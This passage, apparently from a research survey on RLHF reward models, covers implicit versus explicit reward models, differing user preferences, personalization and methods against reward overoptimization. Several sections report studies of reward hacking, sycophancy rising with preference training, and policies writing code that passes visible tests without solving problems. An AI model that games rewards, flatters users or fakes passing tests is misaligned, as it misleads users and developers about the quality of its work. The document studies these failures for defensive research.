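| No first stage | 59.45 | 60.76 |
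| Full POLAR | 62.60 | 63.18 |

The first stage added 3.15 points for the smaller reward model and 2.42 for the larger. Fine-tuning the policy directly on the reference answers gave only 56.44, so the answers alone don't explain the improvement.

It is less clear what the first stage teaches. A language model's habits, such as opening with a compliment or using many headings, can reveal which model wrote a response without indicating how good the response is. POLAR might learn to notice these habits, and the second stage would have to teach it which ones people care about.

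### When probability is the score

An implicit reward model uses generation very differently. Its score is the log probability of the response itself, relative to a reference model:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x)].

Lin and colleagues showed that implicit reward models rank responses less accurately than explicit ones under controlled distribution shifts. This is surprising, since both kinds can start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons with the same loss. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* traces much of the difference to the words in the responses.

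Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and only four replies are possible. People prefer "Yes" to "No" in the only training comparison. Training multiplies the probability of "Yes" by 2.72, divides that of "No" by 2.72, and then rescales all four probabilities so that they add up to 1. With β = 1, the scores are as follows.

| Reply | Probability before | Probability after | Score |
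|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Sure | 0.30 | 0.22 | −0.33 |
| No | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.33 |
| Never | 0.20 | 0.14 | −0.33 |

The model has learned to rank "Yes" above "No", but it gives "Sure" and "Never" the same score. "Sure" means almost the same as "Yes", but its probability fell as that of "Yes" rose, because the probabilities of all the words that could fill the same position must sum to one.

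In an explicit reward model, if only the scoring layer's weights change, one training step on a preference pair changes the reward of a new response in proportion to

h_new · (h⁺ − h⁻),

where h is a response's embedding and the dot multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. Suppose the embeddings of "Yes" and "No" are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference is (2, 0). If "Sure" has the embedding (0.9, 0.4) and "Never" has (−0.8, 0.5), their rewards change in proportion to 1.8 and −1.6. The explicit model has learned something about both new words because their embeddings reflect their meanings.

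The researchers prove that if the embeddings stay fixed and all responses are one token long, an implicit reward model is exactly 50% accurate on pairs of tokens that never appeared as responses in training. They also prove that an explicit model can rank such pairs correctly if the embeddings separate good responses from bad. With longer responses, the implicit model can do worse than guessing, because raising the probability of one wording can lower that of a paraphrase.

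An experiment with longer responses confirmed the prediction. The researchers wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly, including on new prompts. On paraphrased responses to new prompts, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, while the implicit ones preferred the wrong paraphrase almost every time and were only 1.9% accurate.

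The researchers then trained six language models of up to 8 billion parameters on realistic data. They used either UltraFeedback, which consists mostly of general requests, or RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Familiar | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
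| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Familiar | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General requests and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit reward models, which use a response's probability as its score, did worse than explicit ones whenever similar content was worded differently. But after training on UltraFeedback, they did 9.9 points better on mathematics and code. The researchers don't explain this reversal. Implicit models therefore aren't always worse, and they might do better for a developer who expects new subjects rather than new wordings.

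Another possible cause they tested is that an implicit model has to learn to write good responses, which can be harder than recognizing them. The test task was to find a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point in a graph once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but believed to be hard to find. The implicit model told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model (98.0%), yet it couldn't generate a single valid route.

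The formula for the score explains how this is possible. If training raises the probability of a correct route from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹, the route's score rises by 2.3β, but the model will still almost never write it. One further control based explicit models' scores on every token's embedding, and another removed the reference model from implicit models. The gap remained in both.

### Training on text and scoring by probability

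These results are compatible because the methods use generation for different purposes. In GRM and GRAM, learning to write responses changes the network's features, but the final judgement comes from a scoring layer or a label token, so two paraphrases can both score well without competing for probability. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* supports this explanation with a test in which a language model answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a response was good. Reward models that used the probability of "Yes" handled paraphrases about as well as those with a scoring layer. The weakness therefore comes from scoring a response by its own probability, not from using a language model's output in general.

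GRM's results are harder to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding that learning p(x) did not improve results for the worst group. The findings may differ partly because GRM starts with a trained language model, which has useful features to protect, whereas Li and colleagues' networks started with none. The tests also measure different things. GRM and GRAM improved average accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks, but that doesn't establish that they rely less on shortcuts such as length.

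Li and colleagues' classifier uses probability as its score, and it worked well. It is trained to predict all the words that go with each label. An implicit reward model has a similar formula, but the preference loss only requires it to get the difference between two responses right, so it can stop learning once a few words are enough to do that.

A reward model closer to Li and colleagues' method would learn one language model of preferred responses and another of rejected ones, then use the score

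log p(y given x, preferred) − log p(y given x, rejected).

Suppose one response has a probability of 0.03 under the first model and 0.01 under the second, and another response has probabilities of 0.02 and 0.04. Their scores are 1.10 and −0.69, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the first response an 86% chance of being preferred. Bayes' rule gives the same probability if the two responses are independent given the prompt and the labels.

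None of the reward models above works this way, so it is unclear whether the gains on Waterbirds and CivilComments would carry over to preferences. The method could also have the same problem with paraphrases, since a good answer in unusual words may be improbable under both models and get an unreliable score. It would not need a model of prompt frequency, because putting the two responses in random order makes the label independent of the prompt, so p(x) cancels from Bayes' rule.

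## Whether it matters who writes the prompts and who judges the answers

The case for modelling only preferences assumes that people would still judge any two responses the same way after the prompts change. A user shift breaks that assumption, and more data from the old users doesn't repair it. If users differ, the preference a reward model learns for a prompt is an average over the people who send it:

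P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = Σ_u p(u given x) × P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x and u).

Suppose novices always prefer a long answer to "How does a vaccine work?" and experts always prefer a short one. If novices send 80% of these prompts and users judge the answers themselves, the long answer wins 80% of comparisons. A reward model with unlimited data scores it log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 higher than the short one. If the assistant is then deployed in a hospital where novices send only 30% of these prompts, the long answer wins 30% of comparisons and should score 0.85 lower than the short one, even though the prompt and both answers are the same.

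Knowing p(x) wouldn't help, because the question could make up 1 in 1,000 prompts in both places. A developer who recorded which judges were novices could learn each group's preference separately, then combine them in the new proportions or give each group the answer it prefers.

The mix of prompts can still provide a clue about the users. Suppose 1% of novices' prompts and 10% of experts' prompts contain medical jargon. If the share of prompts sent by experts rises from 20% to 50%, the share containing jargon rises from 2.8% to 5.5%. A model of p(x) could detect this rise, but the same rise could also occur if the existing users became more interested in medicine. A reward model can also use jargon as a clue that the user is an expert, but the strength of that clue depends on the share of prompts that experts send. By Bayes' rule, a prompt with jargon comes from an expert 71% of the time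 if experts send 20% of prompts, and 91% of the time if they send 50%.

### How much real users differ

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. People's backgrounds partly predicted what they asked about. Older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. But people with different backgrounds often asked the same thing, and their ratings still differed. Among the US participants, the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared beside up to three others.

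The choice of judges also affected who benefited. When Kirk and colleagues let 100 random white Americans choose one model for everyone, their choice suited the US sample as a whole at least as well as the choice of 100 representative Americans, but it suited non-white participants less well.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces many disagreements between annotators to sensible causes, such as responses that assume different levels of expertise. But some disagreement is just inconsistency. In a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their own comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% if they had called it slightly better. Two people who disagree about a close comparison may therefore have the same preferences.

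### When other people judge the answers

When contractors judge the responses, as they did for InstructGPT, the reward model learns the contractors' average preferences, which can differ from the users' even before any shift. *Online vs Offline* (2024) found that outside raters' scores for empathetic chatbots did not match the scores of the people who had talked to them. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) found a similar mismatch for summaries. Users can also misjudge what helps them. In the same study's crossword test, they clearly preferred one language model's help, but it significantly improved their accuracy on only one of five puzzles.

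Asking users to judge the answers to their own prompts creates another problem. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* gives the example of medical experts who ask about niche topics and also prefer detailed answers. A reward model can't learn from such data whether the detail suits the question or the person.

The researchers simulated this with the ordinary and the harmful requests in HH-RLHF. One group judged helpfulness and the other judged harmlessness, and each reward model received the judge's objective as an input. They varied how often the type of prompt matched the objective, using artificial labels for the mismatched cases.

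| Training prompts that match the judge's objective | Standard model, matched test | Standard model, mismatched test | Adversarial model, matched test | Adversarial model, mismatched test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 67.9% | 61.3% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

The adversarial model has a separate scoring layer for each objective. A second network is trained to predict the objective from the reward model's internal features, while training adjusts those features to make the prediction fail. This pushes the reward model to discard information about the type of prompt, which a joint model would need to predict which prompts occur.

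When every training prompt matched the objective, the adversarial method didn't help with mismatched cases. Some of the judgments in the data have to come from people who wouldn't have written the prompt, which a developer can arrange by assigning prompts to judges at random.

### How pooled comparisons become a ranking

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything, such as the judge's identity, that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model. They prove that when all pairs of responses are equally common in the data, ordinary preference training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats each of the others.

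Suppose 60% of people rank three responses in the order a, b, c, and 40% rank them b, c, a. If the data compare only a and b, then a wins 60% of the time and gets the higher score. The table shows what happens when the data also include comparisons with c.

| Response | Share won against a | Share won against b | Share won against c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| b | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
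| c | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Now b has the highest total. The best Bradley-Terry fit scores b about 0.31 above a, and so predicts that 58% of people would choose b over a, although only 40% do. The ranking of a and b changed because of which other responses the data contained. Nobody changed their mind, and the majority preferences don't form a cycle.

It's debatable whether b is the worse choice, since everyone ranks it first or second and 40% rank a last. But the developer may not know that training applies this rule, and judges can exploit it. If the people who like a best pretended to prefer c to b, the totals would be 1.2 for a, 0.8 for b and 1.0 for c, so a would come first.

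Pooled comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from rich families and would rather not read about grants for poor students. Suppose 80% of users lose 0.1 units of value from reading about the grants, and the other 20% gain 1 unit. Mentioning the grants adds 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12 units on average, but an answer that mentions them loses 80% of comparisons.

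A proof shows that when comparisons are pooled without recording context such as who judged each answer, no deterministic method can always recover the ranking of responses by average value, even with unlimited data. Ordinary training does recover it when the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every response.

### Learning a distribution of scores

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the network outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s for each response, and

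P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = Φ((m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If one mean is 1 higher than the other, the preference is 92% when both standard deviations are 0.5, and 64% when both are 2. A large s therefore indicates a response on which judgements vary. A second, categorical version outputs a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores.

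Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the method on HH-RLHF, without giving the reward models any label for whether a judge had assessed helpfulness or harmlessness. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. In the "cautious" rows, they scored each response by the first percentile of its distribution. Under this rule, a response with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 scores −2.65, and one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores −0.16, so the less divisive response ranks higher.

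| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

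Both versions that learned a distribution did worse than ordinary training until the researchers used the cautious scores, so learning a distribution did not by itself make the reward models safer. The best cautious version nearly halved the rate of harmful choices but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points.

Caution makes sense when a response could be judged dangerous. It makes less sense for the vaccine question, where it would favour an answer that neither group strongly dislikes over the answers each group likes best. The distribution doesn't show which users hold which view, so a developer can't use it to give different people different answers.

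### How far a shared policy can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average value users can lose when one policy learns from everyone's comparisons. In their model, each user values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses y₁ over y₂ with probability σ(γ × (value of y₁ − value of y₂)). A larger γ makes choices more consistent. An alignment method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any permitted policy could reach to the average value of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half of the average value that was possible.

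Suppose γ is 5. One fifth of users value response a at 1 and response b at 0, and the rest value a at 0 and b at 0.1. The first group chooses a 99.3% of the time and the second chooses it 37.8% of the time, so a wins 0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 = 50% of comparisons. The comparisons show a tie, even though a's average value is 0.2 and b's is 0.08. The logistic function flattens out for large differences, so a difference in value ten times as large has less than ten times the effect on the votes.

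Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(γ / 2) × (1 + e^(−γ)) / (1 − e^(−γ)),

which is 2.53 when γ is 5. Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat on average in direct comparisons, achieves this limit. The usual method of fitting one Bradley-Terry reward model and maximizing its score has a distortion of at most the square of that number, 6.4, if the policy can move as far as it likes from its starting model.

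If the policy must stay close to its starting model, the distortion of the usual method can grow exponentially with γ. The proof uses a response c that is very common in the comparisons but that the policy almost never writes. The reward model fits the comparisons with c and gets the rare ones between a and b wrong, though a and b are the two responses the policy has to choose between. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the compared responses match what the starting model writes. These results are worst cases, and they don't depend on p(x) because the analysis takes one prompt at a time.

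Asking the same people more than once would recover some of the lost information. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study how to rank language models by average value when each user can repeat a comparison. With a simple method, halving the smallest difference in average value can require four times as many repeats per person. Their better methods need only a fixed number of extra repeats. Real data fall far short of this, since the Chatbot Arena dataset of January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average. The proofs also assume that repeated answers are independent, but people may remember what they chose before.

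Another option is to use information about which group a user belongs to. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the guarantee for Nash learning to every group at once, even if the groups overlap and each user makes only one comparison. They tested their method on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without groups, so that group got about 93% of the achievable value instead of 78%. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the worst-case guarantee is no better than without groups.

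### Reward models that take the user into account

A user-conditioned reward model computes r(x, y, u), so the same answer can get different scores for different people. Few people supply enough comparisons to train a whole network, so most methods share the network and learn only a few numbers per user. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, compute several base rewards φ₁, φ₂, … for each response and combine them with weights for each user:

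r(x, y, u) = w₁(u) × φ₁(x, y) + w₂(u) × φ₂(x, y) + …

If one base reward measured thoroughness and another brevity, novices would put more weight on thoroughness and experts more on brevity. But the network learns the base rewards, so they may not have such clear meanings. Cai and colleagues also train starting weights from which the model can adapt to a new user after a few examples.

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on two datasets of real people's choices. Unseen users took no part in the shared training, but each supplied some comparisons (12 on Chatbot Arena) before the test.

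| Reward model | Summaries, seen users | Summaries, unseen users | Arena, seen users | Arena, unseen users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Bradley-Terry reward for everyone | 63.2% | 64.3% | 80.3% | 78.1% |
| Cai and colleagues' method | 70.0% | 69.8% | 80.7% | 77.2% |
| PerSPL | 70.7% | 70.1% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

For summaries, both personalized methods were clearly better than a single reward for everyone. On Arena, Cai and colleagues' method made almost no difference. PerSPL gained about three points, but it also learned from extra unlabeled responses, so personalization may not explain the whole gain.

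To use those extra responses, PerSPL predicts whether each user would like them by comparing their scores with that user's threshold. The scores must be comparable across prompts, so the prompt offset matters, and here it can also differ between users. Xu and colleagues set this offset by convention, penalizing the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair.

The largest test with real people found only a small benefit from personalization. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first was an unmodified Llama model. The second was trained with DPO on all participants' pooled preferences, and the third also learned a set of numbers representing each participant. The fourth received a written description of the participant.

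| Chatbot | Chosen as best after the first response | Average rating relative to the unmodified model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on pooled preferences and each user's own | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

About three quarters of the improvement in ratings came from the pooled data. Kirk and colleagues point out that pooled training can personalize somewhat, because users tend to ask different things and the model can learn which answers go with which prompts. The experiment tested policies, so it didn't directly measure how accurately a user-conditioned reward model would score responses.

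They also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. Even after reading the real conversations, it picked the participant's favourite chatbot only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time. This is a reason to give less weight to PerSPL's gains on two other datasets with simulated users, where it was 6.5 and 8 points more accurate on unseen users than the shared reward.

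### Too little data, flattery and privacy

A user-conditioned reward model can easily get a person's preferences wrong when it has only a few of their comparisons. Suppose someone prefers short answers 70% of the time. After three comparisons, there is a 22% chance that they have chosen the long answer in most of them. After 12, the chance is 4%, with another 8% chance of a tie. That error rate is tolerable for one trait, but people differ in many traits. Sharing base rewards across users reduces how much the model must learn about each person.

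A user profile can also replace comparisons. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) describes a ranker that receives only a profile of the user. When choosing among 64 candidate texts, it picked texts with about as much word overlap with a reference text as those picked by a reward model fitted to each user's own comparisons. Word overlap captures only part of what a user might want.

Learning what each person likes may also teach a model to tell people what they want to hear. In PRISM-X, both chatbots trained on preferences were more sycophantic than the others, by 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and did more to build a relationship with the user. With response length and the other measured traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a user rating 2.25 points higher.

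Pooled training therefore already encourages flattery, and giving the reward model information about the user could make that flattery more targeted. An answer about vaccines should adapt to the user's expertise, but it shouldn't agree that vaccines don't work because the user believes so. Preference pairs record the influence of expertise and belief in the same way, so a developer has to decide which facts about a user the reward may depend on.

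Those facts are also private. Participants in PRISM-X found it much more acceptable for a chatbot to learn from their stated preferences or ratings (74.2 out of 100) than from information it gathered passively, such as chat histories or psychological traits (52.5). The earlier PRISM study replaced names with codes but still warned of privacy risks because the conversations were so sensitive.

Users can avoid some of this by putting the relevant context in the prompt, for example asking for an explanation suitable for a nurse. An ordinary reward model can then use that context without a record of who is asking, although RMGAP's results suggest that it often won't.

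## Whether modelling the data distribution reduces reward hacking

Policy training shifts the distribution of responses but usually not the distribution of prompts, p(x), because the developer chooses a set of prompts beforehand and samples from it throughout. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that, for any one prompt, training moves probability toward high-scoring responses, which determines where the reward model has to extrapolate. When p(x) stays the same throughout training, a model of p(x) alone cannot detect this shift.

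Suppose a policy can give three answers to one prompt, and a detector measures how far each is from the reward model's training data. The last column subtracts a penalty of 0.2 per unit of distance.

| Answer | Reward | Distance | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Second | 2.4 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Third | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

The first answer has the highest reward, but its reward is the least trustworthy. With the penalty, the second answer scores highest, as it would with any penalty between 0.12 and 0.8 per unit. A penalty that depends only on the prompt lowers all three scores equally, so the first answer still scores highest, however rare the prompt is.

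A joint model of prompts x and responses y has log density log p(x) + log p(y | x). Only the second term differs between responses to the same prompt, so modelling the prompts doesn't help stop a policy from choosing a response that exploits the reward model. A model of the data can do that only if it models the responses.

### How a score rises while quality falls

Gao and colleagues measured this kind of reward hacking in 2022. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of tests they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true, or "gold", standard. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices and optimized policies against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing, a pattern they called overoptimization.

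The results followed simple formulas. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under best-of-n selection is

d × (α − β d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses. At d = 5 the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the last term is β log d instead of β d.

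Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Then the gold score rises half as fast as the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses leaving the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

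Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced overoptimization. A KL penalty made training settle closer to the starting policy, much as stopping early would, but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that policy. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL result may depend on their settings.

How far can a policy safely move? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an answer from a simplified model in which each response has a normally distributed quality. The best achievable improvement grows roughly as

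√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further brings no more improvement and risks overoptimization.

They tested the dependence on M, the number of comparisons, with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, and measured best-of-n selection on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M. Log M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. If the improvement were exactly proportional to √log M, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. Broader preference data therefore help against reward hacking, but a small gain requires many more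 comparisons.

### Penalizing tokens the preference data would not produce

A KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the starting policy, but a reward model's errors depend on how far an answer is from the reward model's training data. If the starting policy rarely writes a kind of answer that is common in the preference data, the KL penalty discourages the policy from using answers that the reward model can judge well.

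*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures the second distance directly. Its network has a scoring layer and a language-model layer side by side, as GRM does. The language-model layer learns to predict the next token in the preference data's responses, so it models p(y given x). A token counts as supported if this layer gives it a probability above zero. Since language models give every token some probability, a working version needs a cut-off above zero.

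Dai and colleagues build on PPO, which trains a second network to estimate how much reward will follow from each point in a response. They set the target for this estimate to the lowest possible value after an unsupported token and leave it unchanged after a supported one. They prove that, in theory, training then keeps improving the policy until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens. A penalty on the whole response would also change the ranking of answers that the reward model can judge correctly.

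To check that support matters, they collected responses written during policy training and paired each with a response from the starting policy. The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs when the responses contained only supported tokens, and on 58.10% when they contained any unsupported tokens. Unsupported tokens became more common later in training, and by then the policy had also had more time to find the reward model's weaknesses, which may explain part of the gap.

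The training results are stronger evidence. The gold model had 8 billion parameters, the policy 7 billion, and the proxies between 774 million and 2.7 billion. With the new method, the gold score kept rising for all three proxies. Most of the alternatives overoptimized, including ordinary PPO, a KL penalty, and two ways of combining four reward models. In the runs that overoptimized, the number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply as the gold score fell. The new method also avoided overoptimization at KL divergences where policies with a KL penalty had already started to get worse, so distance from the starting policy did not by itself cause the decline.

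The criterion is strict because one unsupported token makes the whole response unsupported. If each token independently has a 0.5% chance of being unsupported, a 200-token response has a 63% chance of containing at least one. A harmless rare name could count against a response as much as an exploit.

### Compressing what the reward model sees

Distance between exact wordings may be the wrong measure if differently worded answers can be equally good. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* instead trains the reward model to discard features that don't help predict preferences, then measures distance between the remaining features. The method, InfoRM, dates from 2024, and the 2025 version adds a penalty during policy training.

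InfoRM describes each response by a short list of numbers. For each number, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, draws a random value from that normal distribution, and computes the reward from the drawn values. Training minimizes the usual preference loss plus a charge for information. The charge is proportional to the KL divergence between each distribution and a standard normal one,

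½ (μ² + s² − 1 − log s²).

A number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 incurs no penalty, but it is pure noise and carries no information about the response. One with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 incurs a penalty of 2.32. Training therefore pushes the network to drop a feature unless it improves predictions enough to outweigh its penalty.

For policy training, the researchers run the starting policy's responses through InfoRM and compute the mean and covariance of the resulting compressed features. They then lower each new response's reward in proportion to its Mahalanobis distance from those responses. The reference point is again the starting policy, not the preference data. Unlike a KL penalty, this penalty does not lower the reward of a response that is worded very differently if its compressed features remain similar.

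They tested this on four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, on requests for help and on attempts to provoke harmful answers. Each cell gives the shares of comparisons that the first policy won and lost. The rest were ties.

| Policies compared | Requests for help | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM against a standard reward model | 40.5% won, 20.1% lost | 69.2% won, 6.5% lost |
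| InfoRM against a standard reward model with a KL penalty | 63.1% won, 12.1% lost | 25.1% won, 27.3% lost |
| InfoRM with the distance penalty against InfoRM alone | 25.8% won, 20.8% lost | 43.6% won, 17.9% lost |
| InfoRM with the distance penalty against InfoRM with a KL penalty | 62.4% won, 16.8% lost | 32.0% won, 26.0% lost |

InfoRM's lead on requests for help was much larger when the standard reward model was used with a KL penalty. That penalty seems to have made the policy safer on harmful requests but much less helpful. The distance penalty improved safety by a similar amount without that loss of helpfulness.

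InfoRM and the standard reward model were almost equally accurate on held-out helpfulness comparisons (73.6% and 73.4% for Llama 3 8B) but produced clearly different policies. This supports a warning in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't guarantee a good policy, because optimization moves the policy toward responses those pairs may not contain.

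The distance can also be used to detect reward hacking during training. The researchers flag a response if they expect fewer than 1% of the starting policy's responses to lie that far out, and they track the share of responses flagged. This share stayed low at first and then rose sharply, at which point a developer could stop training. The responses that GPT-4 identified as hacked consistently lay far out. The same method worked less well with a standard reward model's features, where outliers were scattered and didn't reliably indicate hacking.

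GPT-4 identified hacked responses using a list of known symptoms, such as excessive caution, repetition and drifting off topic, so the experiments provide little evidence about hacks with other symptoms.

### Searching for bad answers with high scores

Another way to find unreliable scores is to see where several reward models disagree. Suppose two models score one answer 5 and 1, and another answer 2.5 and 2.3. The first answer has the higher average, 3 against 2.4. Subtracting each answer's standard deviation from its average gives 1 and 2.3, so the second answer wins. But if both models score the first answer 5, nothing is subtracted and it wins, even if it is a bad answer.

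*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* measures how closely disagreement tracks the gold score. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary responses from the starting policy, and −0.70 on responses that a second policy produced by looking for disagreement. Penalizing disagreement during training may therefore add mostly noise while responses are ordinary, and become useful only once they are strange.

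The researchers instead used disagreement between reward models to find training data. They trained a search policy to write answers that one reward model rates highly and another rates poorly. They kept the roughly 1,000 clearest cases, paired each with a good ordinary response, and added the pairs to the preference data with the ordinary response marked as better. Then they trained a new reward model from scratch and repeated the search. After two rounds, the search no longer found such answers.

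The search also worked on three leading open reward models. In 79% to 100% of cases, human judges agreed that the answer the reward model scored higher was the worse one. Some of these answers had obvious defects, so the models still made large errors despite their high benchmark accuracy.

With the retrained reward model, a policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary one. The policy's best performance rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that it started to decline later. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. Using many more than 1,000 of the new examples made the policy worse, probably because they were too similar to one another. The procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

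This method uses disagreement between two models to find regions where the reward model is wrong, then corrects the rewards there with new preference pairs. It never estimates a density. The search misses any bad answer that both models rate highly, and such answers are likely when the models learned from the same data.

### Auditing the reward model's internal features

A reward is a single number, and the network discards a lot of information to produce it. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the discarded information to tell good answers from hacks that score just as well.

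The method trains two networks against a fixed reward model. A "Hacker" policy is trained to produce answers with high rewards, and an "Auditor" uses the reward model's features for each answer to estimate the probability a that the answer is genuinely good. The Hacker is also rewarded for raising a, so it learns to evade the Auditor, while the Auditor keeps training on the Hacker's latest answers.

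The Auditor's examples of good answers are preferred responses from the preference data. Examples of hacks are harder to choose, because some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers really are good. Beigi and colleagues look for answers that get a higher reward than the preferred response but differ from the rejected response in a different way. For example, if the preferred response differs from the rejected one mainly in features related to accuracy, but the Hacker's answer scores even higher because of features related to length, the Hacker's answer is probably a hack.

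The finished Auditor then adjusts the reward in ordinary policy training:

adjusted reward = r(x, y) × a^γ,

where γ sets the severity. On 500 good answers and 500 hacks with similarly high rewards, averaging 0.91 and 0.89, the Auditor's average estimates were 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, an answer at the first value keeps 79% of its reward and one at the second keeps 4%. GPT-4, which read only the text, separated the two groups less clearly, with averages of 0.78 and 0.34.

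Multiplying the reward by the Auditor's factor makes the prompt offset matter again. Suppose two answers have rewards of 3 and 2, and the Auditor gives the first, suspicious answer a factor of 0.5 and the second a factor of 1. The adjusted rewards are 1.5 and 2, so the second answer wins. Subtracting 4 from both original rewards changes no preference, but the adjusted rewards become −0.5 and −2, and the suspicious answer wins. A developer therefore has to fix the offset before using this method, whereas subtracting a penalty works at any offset.

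Beigi and colleagues compared the method with several others on three known kinds of reward hacking. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy is how often the policy gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed, and gaming is how often it wrote code to pass the visible tests without solving the problem.

| Training method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Summary length in tokens | Gaming |
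|---|---|---|---|---|
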